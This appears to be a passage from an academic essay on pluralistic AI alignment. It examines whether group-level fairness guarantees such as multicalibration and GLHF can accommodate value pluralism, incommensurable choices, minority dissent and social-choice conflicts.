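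The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. It also allows them to process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions, which makes it easier to record the attributes an audit needs. But it does not specify which combinations of attributes providers must check, and it does not require a chatbot's developer to test whether different groups of users approve of the chatbot's responses.

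## Whether guarantees for groups satisfy value pluralism

An auditor can confirm that a policy meets its guarantee for a group without deciding whether the guarantee is the right one. Pluralistic alignment starts from the fact that people disagree, whereas value pluralism is a claim about values themselves and could be true even if everybody agreed.

### Plural people and plural values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes political pluralism from moral pluralism. Political pluralism concerns the value systems that different people hold and which of them a society should tolerate. Moral pluralism concerns whether there is one basic value or several. Someone can believe there are several and still think that moral questions have objective answers.

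The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a classic statement of moral pluralism in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. People pursue liberty, equality, justice and happiness for their own sake, but achieving one can mean sacrificing another, and no common scale ranks them all. With such a scale, Berlin argued, people could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule. He still thought trade-offs were possible. For example, societies restrict freedom by compelling children to go to school because they judge ignorance to be worse than the loss of freedom.

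A single person can face such a conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly what each option would achieve. Adding more groups to a class does not help here, because the conflict is within one person.

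### Options that a number cannot rank

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Their main example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original two careers are not equally good.

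No utility function can represent this, because it would have to assign each option a number. If neither career is better, their numbers must be equal, and any improvement to the legal career would then make it the better option.

Comparison data could reveal the pattern, but the Bradley–Terry model hides it. Suppose people like this choose the improved legal career over the original 55% of the time, and split 50–50 whenever the musical career is one of the two options. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit places the musical career halfway between the two legal ones:

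| Comparison | Actual choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Improved legal over original legal | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Improved legal over musical | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Musical over original legal | 50.0% | 51.7% |

The model gives a complete ranking that nobody holds, and it is off by less than 2 percentage points. Estimating one of these rates that precisely takes about 6,600 answers, according to the earlier sampling formula.

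GLHF's guarantee about comparisons still holds under value pluralism, because it holds however people choose, but its guarantee about welfare does not, because it assumes that every response has a utility for every person. Even the guarantee about comparisons can be a poor fit for some choices. If people in the student's position split evenly between two pieces of advice, a policy that picks one by coin flip satisfies the guarantee exactly. Wang considers an arbitrary pick fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often unfitting for a choice like the student's.

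Approval rates don't require a common scale. The student can approve of both pieces of advice without ranking them, and a multicalibrated predictor only estimates how many people approve. A developer introduces a common scale later, by serving the response with 71% approval instead of the one with 70%.

Sometimes even asking for a comparison is a mistake. Raz imagines someone who is offered money to leave their spouse for a month. People usually react to such an offer with indignation. Raz's explanation is that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship, not that companionship is worth more. An annotation task that requires a choice would record an answer even from people who reject the question. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that Raz's explanation makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in.

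### Rival explanations of hard choices

Not everyone accepts that incommensurable options exist. Some philosophers think a full ranking exists but people do not know it. In that case, a single utility is the right target, and more information would help. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which option is better. A single utility would then be one of several acceptable ways to make the ranking precise.

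Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options are *on a par* when they are comparable but none of those three relations holds. As Andersson and Hsieh explain, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using a series of sculptors. The series begins with Michelangelo, each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor, and if one small step cannot turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

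Chang adds that when options are on a par, people can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. An assistant that picks for them takes away that opportunity. Berlin made the related point that people value the freedom to choose so highly because their ends conflict.

Value pluralism does not depend on how this dispute ends. Andersson and Hsieh note that pluralism does not entail incommensurability, because someone could hold several basic values and still rank every option. A single utility function is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that there are many values, but not with Berlin's claim that no single scale ranks them all.

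### Keeping the values apart

The best defense of group guarantees is that they don't require a single utility. A developer can ask people to rate each response separately for honesty, kindness and respect for freedom, then predict each rating. The true average ratings meet every accuracy requirement at once, so multicalibration can cover all the values as well as all the groups. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend rewards with several components because a model can then show where a choice is hard.

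Choosing a response is more difficult, because a group no longer has a single best lottery. Suppose a group rates three responses as follows:

| Response | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A lottery that serves X and Y equally often averages 0.55 on each value, so it beats Z on both. A guarantee could therefore require that no fixed lottery do better for the group on every value. This would rule out always serving Z but allow X, Y and every mixture of the two.

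Wang describes a real case with this structure. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States and measured deaths, regional differences in access, and transport distances under each. They discarded every policy that another one matched or beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

But Wang objects that this procedure cannot identify hard choices. Options can remain on such a shortlist because they are incommensurable, because they are equally good, or because one is far better overall but slightly worse on some minor count. Wang's example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the cake stays on the shortlist because it is the better option for someone who wants cake.

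Omniprediction offers a partial answer. Suppose a user is sure only that an unwelcome response is between 1 and 4 times as bad as a missed welcome one. The earlier formula then puts the cutoff for showing a response between 0.5 and 0.8. The system can show responses with a prediction of 0.8 or more, withhold those below 0.5, and ask the user about the rest. It would ask about a draft with a prediction of 0.65 and also about an improved draft at 0.68, just as a slightly better legal career does not settle Raz's choice. The cake would cause no difficulty, because every value in a sensible range gives the same answer.

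This lets a system identify hard choices without treating them as resolved. It does not show whether the range reflects incommensurability, vagueness or ignorance, and someone has to set the range's limits. Asking the user also takes time. Wang considers human involvement insufficient in many settings, and a self-driving car that selects a path at every time step cannot stop to ask.

### Which guarantee fits which form of pluralism

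The three forms of pluralistic alignment concern the diversity of people more than the diversity of values. For these forms, Wu and Bodhwani separate how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgements define success. Group guarantees mostly address the second question. They replace one reference population with billions of them, but the developer still has to decide what to do for each one.

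| Form | Closest guarantee | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Multiaccuracy for each possible answer | Good |
| Steerable | GLHF | Approximate |
| Overton | None for a class of groups | None |

Multiaccuracy can provide distributional pluralism if the model predicts how likely each person is to give each answer and then draws its own answer with those probabilities. Within a group, how often the model gives each answer then equals the average probability it predicted for that answer. Multiaccuracy for every answer therefore means that the model matches the opinions of every group in the class. Small errors still matter for rare views, because with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the model may never give an answer that 4% of a group would give. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for separate evidence that a model preserves the full range of answers.

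They also warn against combining overlapping groups with the usual weighted average. In the earlier example of four equal parts of a population, 80% of people over 50 and 70% of religious people approved. Averaging the two gives 75%, but 60% of the whole population approved. The average counts religious people over 50 twice and leaves out younger people who are not religious.

GLHF only approximates steerable pluralism, because it measures whether a group's members prefer a response, not whether the response follows a stated perspective. Religious users might prefer a short, friendly answer to one that follows their doctrine closely. If a user asks for a Kantian view of a dilemma, there may be no recorded group of Kantians whose comparisons could be used to judge the response.

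Overton pluralism requires an answer to include every reasonable view, which an average over a group cannot ensure. Proportional representation also fits poorly, because it gives views shares of a list of responses, while Overton pluralism only requires each reasonable view to appear on it. Someone also has to judge which views are reasonable. The procedure of Kraiczy and colleagues, in which people buy responses for a list, comes closest to meeting the requirement, but it uses no group class and cannot make that judgement. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work published up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference. None studied Overton pluralism for countries or smaller groups.

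The forms can also conflict, and a developer then has to choose between maximizing welfare and matching the group's opinions. Suppose 80% of a group value only response A and 20% value only response B, and nothing in their records distinguishes them. Giving everyone A achieves the highest possible welfare, 0.80. Matching the group's opinions means giving everyone A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, which lowers welfare to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

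### Dissent inside a group

In that example, a policy that always serves A meets GLHF's standard perfectly, although a fifth of the group gets nothing. A group's average can look good even when a minority within the group is served badly, just as a population's average can.

The standard argument for averaging is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Suppose that every person and the AI system all follow the axioms of expected utility, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

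$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

GLHF applies such a sum once for each group, weighting members equally and everyone else at zero, so it doesn't have to set how much one group counts against another. But it still assumes that a gain of 0.2 for one member can make up for a loss of 0.2 for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing people in this way needs a moral justification that utility theory does not supply.

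A defender of group guarantees can answer that the class of groups should include the dissenters. If they form a group, their best lottery always picks B, and the policy has to serve them nearly as well as B would. This works only if the recorded data identifies them. Demographic traits may not be enough, since Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply. Letting users state what they want is more promising. A setting such as "I prefer B" defines a group just as age or religion does, and people can change it themselves.

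### People and their records

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in a 1989 article that discussed the General Motors case described earlier. The court noted that the company had hired women, but those women were white. Sorensen and colleagues cite Crenshaw when they suggest that developers may need to evaluate attributes in combination. Developers do this when they use group classes built from such combinations.

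Intersectionality is also a criticism of how institutions work, and better categories do not address that criticism. General Motors laid people off by seniority. The rule was the same for everyone, but the company hired no Black women before 1964, so few of them had been there long enough to keep their jobs. A model that predicted these layoffs could be perfectly multicalibrated on Black women. It would correctly give them a high risk, but its predictions would not show that the earlier hiring policy was the cause or that the company could change the seniority rule.

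The reply is that a guarantee about accuracy is not meant to explain injustice. An auditor who finds that a chatbot serves Black women badly has found a problem that needs investigating, and it might have stayed hidden if the class of groups had not included that combination. Wu and Bodhwani defend a similarly limited use of demographic labels. They point out that a label's meaning can change between surveys or social settings, and that labels do not explain why a person holds a belief. Labels can help define and check a reference population, but they do not justify assuming that a group has one characteristic view.

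This reply works better for checking a model than for personalising one. Under GLHF, a religious woman over 50 may get the response that other religious women over 50 preferred, even if none of these traits matters to her on the question at hand.

### Whose judgement, and about what

Developers can manipulate the group class, but even honest ones have to make contested choices. Suppose a joke mocks a minority that makes up 10% of a population. In the minority, 90% consider the joke harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else, which gives 27% overall. A predictor can be exactly right about all three figures without determining whether a chatbot should tell the joke to a user outside the minority. That depends on which group decides, because 80% of the user's own group have no objection but 90% of the people mocked do.

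GLHF is based only on what users want for themselves, so it would tend to serve the joke if members of the majority enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that judgements of harm often call for another approach. A developer could ask mainly the people the harm would affect, because they have the most at stake and tend to know more about it. When people disagree strongly, the developer could even give all the weight to whoever objects most.

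It also matters which question people answer. In another of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The same users might answer differently if asked whether a chatbot should do this, given the law and the effect on writers. A predictor that is multicalibrated for enjoyment need not be accurate about what people consider right.

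Developers can settle some of these disputes by including more groups, which takes little extra data. If two critics propose different lists of groups, a developer can often use both. The smallest protected mass is harder to compromise on, because protecting smaller groups requires data from many more people. Data can't determine whether the reference population should be users, citizens or the people affected. A developer can at least publish these choices with reasons, so that others can contest them.

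### Good results without a say

A policy can serve a group well even though its members never agreed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a basic flaw of aligning AI with preferences, however developers combine them. In their view, preferences are evidence about people's values and reasons, but not the final target. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. Where a system exercises power over people, the standards should also be legitimate and justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

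On this view, a good assistant helps a person facing a hard choice make an informed decision and avoids harming others, without claiming to know which option is best. Such an assistant could have helped Sartre's student think through his choice without scoring either option.

Supporters of group guarantees can reply that their standard resembles a fair agreement. Under GLHF, with enough data, no group has much reason to set up a separate system with one lottery for all its members. Many theories of fair bargaining start from a similar condition, that everyone does at least as well as they would without the agreement.

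But the condition covers only the responses the developer drafted, and the guarantee about welfare can be much weaker than the one about comparisons. People can also have a reason to accept an arrangement without having accepted it. A town council that cancels elections has taken away the residents' vote, even if it then provides excellent services.

The alternative has a similar difficulty. When people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use standards that people would hypothetically agree on, and the developer could again be the one who works out what those standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that people can agree on principles more easily than on one scale for ranking all outcomes, and that separate systems can serve separate aims when they have little effect on other people. They also call for democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems, which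 would turn a hypothetical agreement into an actual one.

### Whether every group has a claim

When a class of groups is defined by simple rules, every large enough group in it gets the same guarantee, whatever its members want. This is harmless for predictions, because correctly estimating how many members of a hateful group would enjoy a demeaning response does not mean endorsing that response.

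Arbitrary groups cause little trouble either. People with even-numbered birthdays probably have preferences close to everyone else's, so protecting them makes the list of groups longer but barely changes the policy.

Equal protection has worse results when the policy is choosing responses. Suppose the members of a hateful group value a demeaning response at 1 and every alternative at 0.1. At $\beta = 4$, GLHF's general bound guarantees the group 48% of its best welfare, so the policy must serve the demeaning response at least 42% of the time. The stronger bound also applies, because the members share a favourite response, and it applies whatever that response is. With enough data, the policy therefore has to serve the demeaning response almost always.

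A developer can prevent this by removing demeaning responses before training, because GLHF compares the policy only with lotteries over the remaining candidates. The group keeps its guarantee, but that guarantee no longer covers the removed responses. Removing them fits what the encyclopedia entry on value pluralism describes as probably the most common form of political pluralism, which asks for tolerance only of reasonable value systems. Sorensen and colleagues also expect developers to disallow some perspectives, and acknowledge that the choice can be subjective or arbitrary.

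Automatically filtering out unpopular views, like the earlier filter for outlying reward functions, would not avoid that choice, since it would treat hateful and merely rare views alike. Vulnerable groups might also need more than equal treatment. If a group has reason to distrust a chatbot, or has always received worse advice, giving it an outcome as good as its best lottery over mediocre drafts does little to make up for that. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would accept some loss to others in order to write better drafts for such a group first.

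### Decisions that everyone has to share

When people have to share one action, group guarantees describe the conflict but do not settle it. Suppose a town must print one of three notices, and its residents rank them like this:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | B | A |

If the notice with the most first choices wins, the town prints A. If the two leaders, A and B, go to a runoff, B wins with 60%. But C beats A with 60% and B with 65%, so a rule based on head-to-head majorities selects C. A reward model fitted to randomly chosen pairs would also rank C first. A perfect predictor for every group of residents would get all these percentages right, but each of the three notices would still be a defensible winner.

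Social choice theory studies how to choose among such rules. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect, and how to combine it. They also apply the theory to constitutions, the written principles that some developers train models to follow. A town could vote once on principles for its notices instead of voting on each notice.

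The theory uses axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should meet. One axiom requires a rule to select any option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. In the example, both the runoff and the count of first choices fail this axiom. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that uses such axioms to prove when alignment methods fail. It describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values.

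Axioms make the reasons for a decision explicit, but people can disagree about the axioms too. A majority rule can also select a notice that most residents slightly prefer and a small group finds unbearable. Group guarantees are useful here because a predictor that is accurate for each group lets the town see whom a notice would hurt before it decides.

Standard voting rules also require a ranking from each person. A resident who considers two notices incommensurable has to invent an order or mark a tie, and neither is accurate. A ballot could let people leave such pairs unranked, but the town would still have to decide how to count them.
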